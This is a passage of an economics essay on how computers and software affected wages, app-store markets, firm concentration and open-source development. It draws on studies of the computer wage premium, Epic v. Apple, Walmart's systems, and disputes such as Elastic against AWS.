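DiNardo and Pischke (*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, 1996, the working paper for a 1997 article) made the same kind of comparison using three West German surveys, each of just under 30,000 people, that also covered other tools. Computer users earned roughly 11 to 17 percent more than similar workers, much as in the United States. But people who used a pen or pencil at work earned 11 to 13 percent more, people who used a telephone 12 to 14 percent more, and people who sat down to work about 10 percent more. Those who used simple hand tools, such as hammers and paintbrushes, earned about 10 percent less.

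Workers who use pencils on the job earn 12 percent more than those who don't, but presumably not because of the pencils. Pencils, telephones and chairs go with office jobs, which pay better for other reasons, and the same might be true of computers. When DiNardo and Pischke compared people within narrow occupations or took account of school grades, the pencil premium shrank but did not vanish, so the usual controls evidently miss some of the other reasons these workers earn more.

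The 1979 German survey also asked about computer skills. About two thirds of the people who had them did not use a computer at work, yet they earned a premium of about 14 percent. Employers may have been paying for some talent or drive that led these people to learn about computers.

Studies that follow the same workers over time avoid part of this problem. DiNardo and Pischke cite French research by Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz in which computer users earned 7 percent more than others, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1 percent. In British data, about two thirds of the premium remained, but everyone in the sample was born in the same week, so the study could not separate the effect of computer use from the faster pay growth of skilled workers.

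DiNardo and Pischke acknowledge that the pencil result does not prove the computer premium was an illusion. In the 1998/99 wave of the German survey, the pencil premium had disappeared but the computer premium remained. Still, it is hard to accept Krueger's 10 to 15 percent as the pay rise an average worker got because their employer bought a computer.

There is also reason to expect the rise to be small, since competitive labour markets, as DiNardo and Pischke point out, reward only scarce skills. If everyone can use a spreadsheet, nobody gets extra pay for it, however much work it saves. The timing also fits Krueger's account poorly. *Computers and the Wage Structure* finds that most of the growth in US wage inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, but by Krueger's own figures fewer than a tenth of workplaces had personal computers in 1984.

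Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked instead which tasks computers took over. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as in adding up a column of invoices. Persuading a client or working out why the invoices don't match is non-routine. Their model of the economy is

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) N^β

where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so a fall in the price of computers drags down pay for routine work. Non-routine workers become more productive because they have more routine work to draw on. With β at 0.5 and N at 4, a rise in R + C from 4 to 16 doubles output. It halves the value of an extra unit of routine work and doubles that of an extra unit of non-routine work.

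To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and the shift was concentrated in industries that adopted computers quickly. In the 1960s, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. They estimate that these changes explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60 percent came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

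That last figure helps explain why Krueger's question was so hard to answer. A secretary who stopped retyping letters and started organising meetings had both a computer and a different job, so the effects of the two were hard to separate. The 60 percent comes from a model, not an experiment, but the pattern fits what happened to accounting clerks and accountants. The gains went more to people whose other work the computer made more useful than to computer users in general.

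### App stores

A small software company in 1983 had to print manuals, copy disks and persuade a distributor or a shop to carry its programs. Apple removed most of that work when it opened the App Store for the iPhone in July 2008. It gave away the development kit, which included a compiler and a simulated phone for testing, and charged $99 a year to put apps in the store. Apple hosted the apps, collected payments and delivered updates in dozens of countries. The developer kept 70 percent of the price, about twice VisiCalc's royalty rate.

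Apple's App Store opened with about 500 apps and had about 1.8 million by 2021. Google's store for Android phones grew just as fast. Many of the sellers were individuals who could not have got a boxed program into shops.

Few app developers made a living from the stores. In the third quarter of 2019, the research firm Sensor Tower counted about 150,000 publishers with some revenue through the two stores. The top 1 percent, about 1,500 companies, took 93 percent of the $22 billion that customers spent. Before the stores' commission, that averaged about $13 million each for the quarter, compared with about $10,000 for the rest. Downloads were a little less concentrated, with 80 percent going to the top 1 percent of publishers. The revenue figures are seven years old and leave out advertising and sales outside the stores.

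Customer spending is just as lopsided. In the 2021 judgment in *Epic Games v. Apple*, a dispute over the App Store's rules, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that games brought in about 70 percent of the store's revenue, all of it from fewer than 10 percent of its customers.

A phone screen shows only a few search results, and people already have apps they like. Coding agents make apps even cheaper to write, but they don't give people more time to try new ones. Apple also gains from this scarcity by selling developers ads in the store's search results.

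### What the stores charge

Apple's standard commission on digital purchases in the United States is 30 percent, or 15 percent for developers in its small-business programme. Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, lost most of its lawsuit against Apple in 2021, but the judge ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying.

Apple allowed the links in January 2024 and charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of using one. This left developers almost no reason to offer them, since they also had to pay a payment processor. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred any commission on such purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but considered a permanent ban on fees excessive. It said Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links once the lower court had approved a rate, as Indie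 Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) recounts.

In August 2026, Apple proposed a fee on purchases made through external links, set at 15 percent for standard apps and 5 percent for small businesses. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that a fee based only on the direct costs of the links would be zero. Apple replies that a zero fee would not account for the value it provides to developers. The court has not yet set a rate, so Apple still collects nothing on these purchases.

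The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding on 11 January 2027. Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia have backed Epic, as have companies including Spotify and Microsoft (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). In a similar case against Google, a jury found in 2023 that the company held an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

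The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors. Apple must allow other app stores on the iPhone and let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. After a long dispute with the European Commission, Apple moved all developers who distribute apps in the EU to new terms on 1 October (Apple, 2026). The commission on purchases through Apple's own system fell from 30 to 26 percent. It is 20 percent if the app uses another payment system, 15 percent if it links to a website, and 5 percent if the customer got the app from outside the App Store (Tsai, 2026, *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*).

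Epic says the new fees violate the Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Changes App Store Fees In EU After Long Legal Battle* (2026). The fee cut is modest. A developer who stays with Apple's payment system now keeps €74 of every €100, up from €70, a rise of less than 6 percent. Apple also still reviews apps that people install from outside its App Store.

Lower app-store commissions may do little to reduce prices. Suppose a developer can sell 1,000 copies of an app at $4 or 700 at $5. The lower price brings in more money, $4,000 against $3,500, and remains the better choice whether Apple takes 30 percent or nothing. If the developer also owes $1.30 in music royalties on each copy, $5 is more profitable with the commission and $4 is more profitable without it. But most apps have almost no cost per copy, so their developers have little reason to pass on the saving. A 2025 study by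 the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers who moved to lower EU commissions kept or raised their prices on about nine in ten products. Apple paid for the study, but the result is consistent with this reasoning.

### What users gained

The revenue figures suggest that app stores concentrate income, but they leave out most of what users got. Gonzalez Rogers found that about 80 percent of apps were free. A free app adds nothing to these figures, even if millions of people use it every day, though many free apps make money from advertising or personal data.

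A large supply of obscure apps is also more valuable than it looks, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. The best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that raised the cost of running apps that handle personal data in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of demand and entry, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce consumer surplus from apps by about a third in the long run.

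That estimate excludes the value of better privacy, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how people choose apps. But it suggests that users can lose a lot when entry becomes harder, even in a market where nearly all the money goes to 1 percent of the sellers.

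## Software that large firms build for themselves

A retailer may write its own program to decide what to restock, and a bank may write one to decide who gets a credit card. Unless the owner chooses to sell the program, competitors have to write their own or do without, whereas anyone can buy a spreadsheet or a phone app.

Companies outside the software business spent $19 billion on internal software in 1985 and more than $240 billion a year by the early 2020s, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an essay by Bessen. In *Unlocking Frontier Technology*, Bessen (2021) reports that such spending nearly matched US investment in non-computer industrial equipment in 2019. Technology giants account for less of this spending than one might expect, as only about 4 percent of software developers work in industries such as software publishing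 and internet search.

### Walmart's distribution system

Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and put a computer in its first distribution centre in 1969. By the late 1970s a network connected all its stores and distribution centres with headquarters. *The Causes and Consequences of Wal-Mart's Growth* (Basker 2007) reports that bar-code readers, which Walmart had in every distribution centre by the late 1980s, halved the labour cost of processing shipments. It also describes Retail Link, software Walmart introduced in 1990 that gives suppliers detailed data on its stock.

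With a system like this, the till records each tube of toothpaste sold, the computer schedules more for the next lorry before the shelf is empty, and the manufacturer knows how much to make. The store needs less space and money for spare stock.

Basker cites calculations that better technology would have cut Walmart's logistics and distribution costs by 5.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2005 if the chain had stayed the same size. Walmart grew by about 12 percent a year, and this growth lowered costs further. A 10 percent rise in sales reduced the cost of making one more sale by about 2 percent.

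Software was only part of Walmart's advantage. Walmart also built its stores close together, and by one estimate a store next to a distribution centre earned $220,000 a year more than the same store would have earned 100 miles away. Its size also gave it power over suppliers. Basker thinks that technology let Walmart grow and that size then amplified the advantage, but says their effects are hard to separate in the data.

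Shoppers got a good part of the gain. Walmart's prices were an estimated 8 to 27 percent below those of other retailers, and competing grocers cut their own prices by 1 to 2 percent soon after a Walmart with a full grocery section opened nearby. Poorer people benefited most because they were more likely to shop there.

The effect on workers is less clear. Basker estimates that a new Walmart added about 50 retail jobs to a county after five years and removed about 30 wholesale jobs. A study with a different method found a net loss of jobs. Another found that ten new Walmarts lowered a state's average retail wage by 2 percent, though it could not fully account for differences between jobs and workers.

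Other retailers could also buy computers and bar-code readers, but few used them to build anything comparable. Bessen and Wang (2024), in *The Intangible Divide*, contrast Walmart with Dollar General, a chain of small discount shops that buys some packaged programs and writes almost no software itself. Between 2013 and 2018, Walmart advertised online for 4,131 software developers and Dollar General for 18. A large Walmart stocks about 140,000 products, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 at a Dollar General. Dollar General survives by locating its stores closer to customers, especially in rural towns.

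### Why the biggest firms build the most

The cost of writing a program is fixed, so a supermarket chain can justify it more easily than a bakery chain with four shops. A firm's size also affects how good a program it can justify building. This table uses invented figures for three retailers, each of which can choose one of three stock-control programs.

| Yearly cost of program | Saving as share of sales | Net gain with sales of $500 million | Net gain with sales of $10 billion | Net gain with sales of $500 billion |
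|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | −$0.5 million | $9 million | $499 million |
| $10 million | 0.2% | −$9 million | $10 million | $990 million |
| $100 million | 0.3% | −$98.5 million | −$70 million | $1,400 million |

The smallest retailer builds nothing. The middle one chooses the $10 million program and gains 0.1 percent of its sales, and the largest chooses the $100 million program and gains 0.28 percent. If the largest retailer uses some of that gain to cut prices, it wins customers, and an even more expensive program may be worth writing the following year.

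Cheaper programming need not widen the gap. If every program in the table cost a tenth as much, the smallest retailer would build the basic one and the middle one would move up to the best. The largest already has the best, so it would save only $90 million, or less than 0.02 percent of its sales. It would pull further ahead only if lower costs made some new and much better program affordable.

The gap in software investment between the biggest investors and other firms widened. Bessen and Wang used US Census surveys to compare the 250 firms that invested most in software in a given year with all the others. Software prices fell 16 percent between 2008 and 2018, while investment by the top 250 rose 48 percent after inflation and investment by everyone else rose 6 percent. The top firms came from more than 100 industries. In any given year, most firms with sales below $1 billion invested nothing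 in software of their own.

Bessen and Wang's explanation is that a leader's spending makes its rivals' software go out of date faster. If a program brings in $1 million a year at first, the interest rate is 5 percent, and competition erodes the income by 15 percent a year, the program is worth $1 million divided by 0.20, or $5 million. A firm would pay $4 million for it. If a large rival keeps improving its own systems and the erosion rises to 35 percent, the program is worth only $2.5 million. A 16 percent price cut, to $3.36 million, would still leave the price above the program's value, and it would encourage the rival to spend more.

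The survey data fit this account. Firms invested less when others in their industry had invested more the year before. For research and development, Bessen and Wang used changes in tax rules to test whether rivals' spending was the cause, and found that it probably was. The evidence on software is closer to a correlation.

Their figures also cover only software that accountants treat as a lasting asset, which excludes many subscriptions and all free programs. Small firms may use these heavily. When Bessen and Wang counted a wider range of software spending, the top 250 were less dominant.

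### How much concentration comes from software

Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, makes the strongest claim, that firms' own IT systems account for most of the rise in US industry concentration and that the four largest firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. Successful firms can afford more programmers, so a correlation alone would not show that the systems caused the rise. Bessen therefore used instrumental variables, a method meant to isolate the part of IT investment that did not result from the firms' success.

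In a later study, *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope*, Jiang and Rubinton (2024) attribute much less to software. They used confidential Census data for 2002 to 2018 and found that only about 3 percent of firms invested in custom software. Firms with more than 100 sites were over 40 percentage points more likely to invest in it than firms with one site. In their model, all of a firm's sites share the same program, so a firm with N sites pays r/N per site for software that costs r.

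They then estimated what would have happened if custom software had stayed as expensive as it was in the late 1980s. By this estimate, cheaper software explains about 20 percent of the increase in the share of sales going to the top 1 percent of firms, and about 20 percent of US productivity growth over the period. Firms that didn't adopt custom software shrank, partly because growth elsewhere pushed up wages.

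Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, studied France, where they had data on firms of every size. They suggest a different reason why size matters, which is that large organisations are hard to coordinate and IT makes it easier. Their equation for a firm's use of IT is

X_I / X_N = W^(−σ) × Y^(ε(1−σ))

X_I is the amount of IT and X_N is the amount of other inputs, such as labour and buildings. W is the relative price of IT and Y is the firm's output. σ is the elasticity of substitution between IT and the other inputs, and ε measures how much the need for IT grows with size. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard's 2020 slides give estimates of 0.225 for σ and 0.389 for ε. The exponent on Y is then about 0.3, so a firm ten times as large uses about twice as much IT per unit of other inputs.

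Suppose a small firm spends 2 percent of its costs on IT and a firm ten times its size spends 4 percent. The model assumes that the relative price of IT fell by 63 percent between 1990 and 2007. If neither firm changed what it bought, the small one's costs would fall by about 1.3 percent and the large one's by about 2.5 percent. The large firm can use the difference to undercut the small one. The slides compare the model's predictions with what happened in France:

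| Change, 1990 to 2007 | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms' share of sales | +5.4 points | +8.1 points |
| Top 5% of firms' share of sales | +2.7 points | +6.4 points |
| Labour share: changes within firms | +2.1 points | +3.8 points |
| Labour share: sales moving between firms | −2.1 points | −3.9 points |
| Number of firms, relative to workers | −3.4% | −14.1% |

Lashkari and colleagues say that IT explains about half of the trends. Coordination accounts for only part of IT's effect. When they removed the link between size and the need for IT from their model, the top 1 percent's share still rose by 3 points.

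The three studies agree that cheaper IT has favoured large firms, but they attribute anywhere from a fifth to most of the rise in concentration to it. Some of the difference comes from what they measured. Lashkari and colleagues count all hardware and software, while Jiang and Rubinton count only custom software. In the American data, among firms that invest in custom software, large firms spend a smaller share of their costs on it than small ones do, whereas in the French data large firms spend a larger share on IT as a whole. Both studies also use a model to estimate how much a fall in the price of IT would have raised concentration, so their results depend on their assumptions about how firms compete.

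### Superstar firms and the labour share

When sales move to large firms, the labour share can fall even if no firm pays its workers less. Suppose one company pays 70 percent of its income to workers and a more profitable one pays 50 percent. If their incomes are equal, their combined labour share is 60 percent. If the more profitable company grows to three quarters of their total income, the combined share falls to 55 percent.

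David Autor, who co-wrote the study of routine tasks, has also studied these "superstar" firms with other co-authors, including in a 2020 paper. According to the summary of this research in an early version of Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard's study (2019), most of the fall in the US labour share came from sales moving to large firms that pay out less of their income in wages, and little came from cuts within firms. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang connect this pattern to computers in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*. In US Census data, firms that used more IT grew larger, and their sales rose by more than their employment.

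France is the main reason not to treat this as a general rule. Sales there also shifted to firms with low labour shares, and by the end of the period this had lowered the national labour share by about 4 percentage points. But the typical firm was paying more of its income to workers, and the two changes cancelled out. Jiang and Rubinton's model also produces only a slight fall in the American labour share, much smaller than the actual one. Software may have helped superstar firms grow, but it may not explain most of what happened to wages.

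### What a rising market share can mean

Concentration was rising long before companies wrote software. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the share of sales and assets held by the top 1 percent of US corporations rose persistently over a century. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining until the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

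Proprietary software can't have caused the first half of that rise in concentration, but it could be the latest version of the same process, since a chemical plant or a research laboratory is also a large fixed cost that pays off best at high volume. Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and IT, and that these industries also grew faster.

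The size of the recent rise is disputed. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calculates that the four largest firms' average share of an American industry rose by just 1 percentage point between 2002 and 2017. Even if software explains most of a change that small, it hasn't transformed the typical industry. The top 1 percent of firms can still gain a lot of share while the top four gain little, because the top 1 percent of an industry with 5,000 firms is 50 firms.

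National figures can also hide what happens locally. Jiang and Rubinton cite work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg that links rising concentration to firms opening more sites. For example, a chain might open a branch in each of ten towns that had one hardware shop apiece, and take half the trade. The largest firm's national share would rise from 10 to 50 percent, but shoppers in each town would have two shops to choose from instead of one, unless the local shop then closed. Basker found that within five years of Walmart's arrival, about four small competitors closed in a county that typically had more than 200 small stores.

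Large firms may also succeed by charging less, as they do in the French model. ITIF found that prices rose more slowly in concentrated industries than in the overall economy, and it found no relationship between concentration and profitability. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that leading firms are mainly exploiting customers who have no alternative.

Bessen worries about the longer run. He estimates that a company's chance of displacing the leader in its industry has halved in 25 years, according to BU Today's *School of Law Expert Jim Bessen’s New Book*. Customers may be getting good prices from today's leaders while losing the better products that a challenger would have brought. Price data don't capture that loss, so they can't settle the argument on their own.

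### When rivals get the same tool

In the main version of Jiang and Rubinton's model, most firms do without custom software, and a fall in its price raises concentration. Jiang and Rubinton also ran a test that bears directly on widely available tools, in which they made every firm use custom software. The same fall in price then reduced concentration, while productivity grew by about as much as in the main version. The likely reason is that among firms that use the software, smaller ones spend a larger share of their costs on it, so they save proportionally more when it gets cheaper.

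In the model, cheap software concentrates sales because few firms use it. If coding agents let most firms build their own programs, the economy would move towards the second case. That would require an enormous increase from 3 percent. The result also depends on the model's assumption that firms know how to use the software they adopt. Cloud services may be a partial precedent, because they let firms rent computing and avoid some of the fixed cost.

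AI before chatbots seems to have followed the older pattern. *Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Tania Babina and co-authors as showing that larger firms invested more in AI over the previous decade and used it to expand into more markets. At that time, a company that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists and train a model on its own data. Neither is necessary to use a general-purpose model today, so the result may be a poor guide to the effects of such models, though it remains a fair warning about systems that depend on private data.

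A leading firm's advantage from its own software can also weaken when someone starts selling similar software. Walmart (2021) announced that it would offer other retailers its technology for online orders and store pickup. Walmart (2024) did the same with Route Optimization, the AI program that plans its lorries' routes. Retail Dive noted that this market was already crowded, with suppliers such as Route4Me and LogiNext selling software for the same job.

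Competitors had also been copying Walmart's methods for years. A Target executive called Target "the world's premier student of Wal-Mart", and *Lessons in Keeping Business Humming, Courtesy of Wal-Mart U* describes how other chains adopted Walmart's practices, including very large stores. Copying spread the productivity gains, but it's hard to tell how much it weakened Walmart's lead. A retailer that buys the route planner still lacks the distribution centres, the sales records and the staff who have spent years fitting the software to the business.

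Standard products also haven't stopped the largest firms from spending more on their own software. Between 2008 and 2018, when packaged and rented business software was widely available, the top 250 firms' investment grew eight times as fast as everyone else's. Part of that difference may just reflect smaller firms switching to subscriptions, which the survey did not count. But large companies evidently still expected to gain from software that their competitors couldn't buy.

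## Open-source software

Developers of open-source software let anyone, including competitors, use and change their code, whereas a retailer that writes its own stock-control program usually keeps the code to itself. The free compiler GCC is an early example of open-source software. Heise online's *Harvard study* reports that open-source code now appears in 96 percent of codebases, the collections of code behind finished programs. Because it is free and so widely used, open-source software is a good test of what happens when everyone can have the same tool.

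### Who writes it, and why

In 1994 Brian Behlendorf ran the web server for *Wired* magazine's site. A web server is the program that sends pages to visitors, and most sites then used a free one from the University of Illinois. Its users wrote corrections and posted them to mailing lists, but the Illinois team, which had lost several members to the browser company Netscape, was slow to respond. Behlendorf and six other users began collecting the corrections, and in 1995 they released their own server, Apache. By November 2000 it ran 59.7 percent of the sites in a survey of nearly 24 million, and Microsoft's server ran 20.2 percent.

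Lerner and Tirole (2002) point out in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that open-source projects are less communal than they look. Anyone could suggest a change to Apache, but only a small group could add it to the official version, and the top 15 developers made more than four fifths of the changes. In a sample of 3,149 projects with nearly 13,000 contributors, more than three quarters of the contributors made only one contribution, while the most active tenth wrote 72 percent of the code.

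The licence determines who can make money from the result. In the 1970s programmers at many institutions improved Unix, an operating system from AT&T, on an informal basis. In the early 1980s AT&T began enforcing its rights over it. Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation responded with the General Public License, or GPL, which stops anyone from turning shared code into a private product. Other licences are looser or stricter:

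| Licence | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|
| BSD, Apache ("permissive") | Anyone may sell a changed version and keep the changes secret |
| GPL | Anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source code on the same terms |
| AGPL | The same, and it also covers people who use the program over a network |
| SSPL (not open source by the usual definition) | Anyone who sells the program as an online service must also publish the software that runs the service |

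Lerner and Tirole use ordinary economics to explain why programmers contribute to open-source software. A programmer takes part if the immediate and later benefits together outweigh what they give up, which is mostly time. An administrator who spends a day fixing a fault in Apache gets a working server, and publishing the fix takes only a few more minutes. Some projects are also more fun than the programmer's regular job. The later benefits are respect from other programmers, job offers and access to investors.

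Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers seeking these later rewards have a stronger incentive to show their talent when more people can see their work and when the work is better evidence of that talent. Programmers therefore prefer projects that already have many other programmers, and a useful but obscure program may get little help. Linus Torvalds, who started the operating system Linux as a student, later worked for a chip company that let him spend about half his time on it. Linux companies also gave him shares when they went public.

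Companies contribute to open-source software because they sell products and services that complement it. Red Hat sells versions of Linux that are easier to install, along with technical support. Eric Allman wrote Sendmail, a free program that handled about 75 percent of internet email in 2000, and founded a company to sell improvements to it. The company paid two engineers to work almost full time on the free version. IBM, which once gave FORTRAN free to customers who paid for its computers, also invested in open-source projects.

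### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, which gives zero for free software. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou instead estimated the cost of replacing open-source software.

They first measured use with two datasets. The Linux Foundation's Census II records the open-source code inside companies' own products, and BuiltWith's data comes from scans of nearly nine million websites. As The Stack describes, they then counted the lines in each package (a ready-made piece of code that other programs can use) and applied a standard model, COCOMO II, to estimate how many hours it would take to write from scratch. They priced those hours with salary data from the 30 countries with the most users on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code.

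Writing all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. For example, a package that would cost $50,000 to write and is used by 2,000 firms adds $50,000 to the first total and $100 million to the second. The ratio of the two totals implies that the average dollar's worth of code is used by about 2,100 firms.

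About 3,000 people, 5 percent of the developers in the data, account for 93 percent of the $4.15 billion worth of programming and 96 percent of the $8.8 trillion that other firms would have spent rewriting it. That averages $1.3 million and $2.8 billion per person. These amounts are not income, and the developers may have earned a good salary for the work or nothing at all.

The $8.8 trillion estimate assumes that, without open-source software, thousands of firms would each write the same code separately, which is unlikely. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that firms could buy the software instead. If the free version of a package vanished, some company would write a replacement and sell it to all 2,000 users. Hoffmann and his co-authors estimated the cost this way in an appendix and got $177 million, about one fifty-thousandth of their headline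 figure. Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, concludes that firms would spend almost nothing extra without open source.

The $177 million figure is also hard to believe, because even if customers paid it every year, sellers would need 23 years to recover the $4.15 billion cost of writing the code. But Whitacre is right about the main point, because a firm that can rewrite a package for $50,000 loses at most $50,000 when the free version disappears, and less if it can buy a substitute or hardly needs the package. For the software in the study, $8.8 trillion is therefore closer to a ceiling on the loss than to an estimate of it.

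The study is also the source of the widely quoted claim that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source. The claim comes from adding the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that the world spent on software in 2020. But the $3.4 trillion is one year's spending, while firms would have to rewrite the code only once. The $8.8 trillion also depends heavily on one programming language, Go, which accounts for more than $5 trillion of it. Whitacre notes that Go was not among GitHub's ten most popular languages.

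But the study leaves out operating systems, which lowers its estimate, and Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, adds that it seems to miss web browsers too. Villa also cites a study for the European Commission that put open source's contribution to the EU economy at €65 billion to €95 billion a year. That figure is probably a better guide to the scale of the benefit, because it estimates output rather than the hypothetical cost of rewriting the software.

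### Which firms and countries gain

Free code helps firms that are equipped to use it. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, studied more than 1,500 American companies between 2000 and 2009. Among those with complementary capabilities, such as technical staff and equipment, a 1 percent increase in the use of free open-source software raised productivity by 0.002 to 0.008 percent. Firms without these capabilities had no such gain.

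If the estimate holds for larger changes, doubling the use of open-source software would raise a capable firm's productivity by 0.14 to 0.56 percent. For a company with $100 million in annual value added, that would be a modest gain of $140,000 to $560,000 a year, from software that has no purchase price.

The effect was smaller for larger firms, which reverses the pattern for custom software. A large company can usually afford to buy or write a program if no free one exists, so the free one makes less difference. Nagle also reports, in *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* (MIT Sloan Management Review), that companies whose employees contributed to Linux got up to twice as much value from using open-source software as companies that didn't. He attributes this to what employees learn from other contributors' feedback. The contributing firms may also have had better programmers to begin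 with.

*Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compared the number of changes that each country's residents made to projects on GitHub with the number of technology companies founded there a year later. A version of the study in Wright's dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. When a country's contributions rose by 1 percent, the number of new IT companies rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The average country had 24 new IT companies a year, so a 10 percent rise in contributions would mean about half a company to one company more.

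Places with many start-ups may simply produce more open-source code. To deal with this, the researchers looked for things that would raise contributions without affecting start-ups directly. One was government policy that favoured open-source software, and another was an economic downturn in a country with a skilled workforce, since programmers with less paid work have more time to contribute. I put less weight on the downturns, because a programmer who loses a job may also start a company.

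Wright and colleagues conclude that open source adds to a country's existing advantages rather than making up for a lack of them. The relationship was stronger where incomes and skills were higher. When they split the countries by income, the estimate for 2000 to 2016 was 0.4 percent in the richer half, and they detected no effect in the poorer half. In the version that used government policies, which covered only 2000 to 2009, the two halves hardly differed. Countries probably do need skills to benefit from open source, given Nagle's findings about firms, but the difference between rich and poor countries is less certain.

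### Elastic against Amazon

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large amounts of data, such as an online shop's products. Its developer, Elastic, published the main code under the permissive Apache licence and sold extra features and a hosted version, which it ran for customers. In 2015 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other firms, began selling its own hosted version. The licence allowed AWS to do this without paying for the code. Firms that already rented from AWS could add search without finding another supplier.

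In January 2021 Elastic stopped releasing new versions under the Apache licence. Customers could choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own licence, which also restricted rival hosted services. Shay Banon, who created the program, explained why in Elastic's *Amazon: NOT OK*. AWS had called its product Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and many people thought the two companies ran it together. Elastic had already sued over the trademark. Banon also believed that a later AWS version contained code copied from Elastic's paid product.

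AWS disputed this account in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. It said it had offered its improvements back to Elastic, and that in 2020 its staff had made more than 230 contributions to Lucene, the free search library that Elasticsearch depends on. It also quoted Elastic's 2018 promise never to change the licence of Elasticsearch's open-source code. In AWS's view, Elastic wanted to shut out competing services to build a bigger business.

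A new licence applies only to new versions, so AWS could take the last version under the Apache licence and develop it separately, as a fork called OpenSearch. The companies settled the trademark case in 2022, and the only service on AWS called Elasticsearch is now Elastic's own. In 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as an option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Banon wrote that the original licence change had been painful but "it worked", because AWS was now committed to its fork and most of the confusion had gone.

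Elastic got AWS to stop using the Elasticsearch name, but AWS still sells hosted search without paying Elastic for the code, though it now has to maintain its own version of the program. Customers can choose between the two versions, which limits what either company can charge.

There is little sign that tightening an open-source licence makes the original company much richer. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined a handful of listed companies that had done so, including Elastic and the database maker MongoDB. According to Slashdot, revenue at all of them kept growing at about the same rate as before. Growth might have slowed without the change, and the sample is too small to settle the question.

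Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for quick access, followed almost the same path. The company behind it said it had paid for most of the development, while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers (ITPro, *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*). It restricted the licence in March 2024. Within days, former contributors started a fork called Valkey with their employers' support. In Valkey's first six months, more contributors came from Amazon than from any other company, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024). In May 2025, Redis added an open-source licence, the AGPL, as an option.

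In Teece's terms, Elastic and Redis had the innovation, and the cloud companies had complements that were harder to copy, namely the machines and existing customer relationships. Users benefited from this. The freedom to fork that kept Elastic from earning more also protected its customers from a sudden price rise.

### What maintainers earn

A maintainer looks after a project by fixing faults, reviewing other people's changes and answering questions. Some do this as part of their job. Organisations put about $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly as employees' time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly twice what Hoffmann and his co-authors say it would cost to write the widely used packages once, although the survey covers a wider range of software. Companies evidently pay for open source, but they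 pay their own staff and can direct them to the projects the company needs.

Independent maintainers depend more on being noticed. A user who reads a project's instructions may hire its author as a consultant, pay for an extra feature or recommend the author for a job. Attention is scarce here too, as only about 8 percent of GitHub's roughly 125 million projects have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like".

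The maker of Tailwind CSS, a free package for designing web pages, earned money by selling ready-made designs to people who found them through its documentation. Koren and colleagues quote its creator as saying that visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent, even though more people use the package than ever. AI coding tools are a plausible cause, since a developer whose AI agent can already use the package doesn't need to read the documentation.

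Lost visits explain only part of the fall in revenue. If each visitor had spent as much as before, revenue would have fallen by 40 percent, not 80, so spending per visit must have dropped by about two thirds. Perhaps the likeliest buyers were the first to switch to AI, or perhaps people stopped paying for ready-made designs because an agent could produce something similar. In the second case, AI competes directly with the maintainer's product, and bringing the visitors back would not restore the income.

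### How AI use could shrink open source

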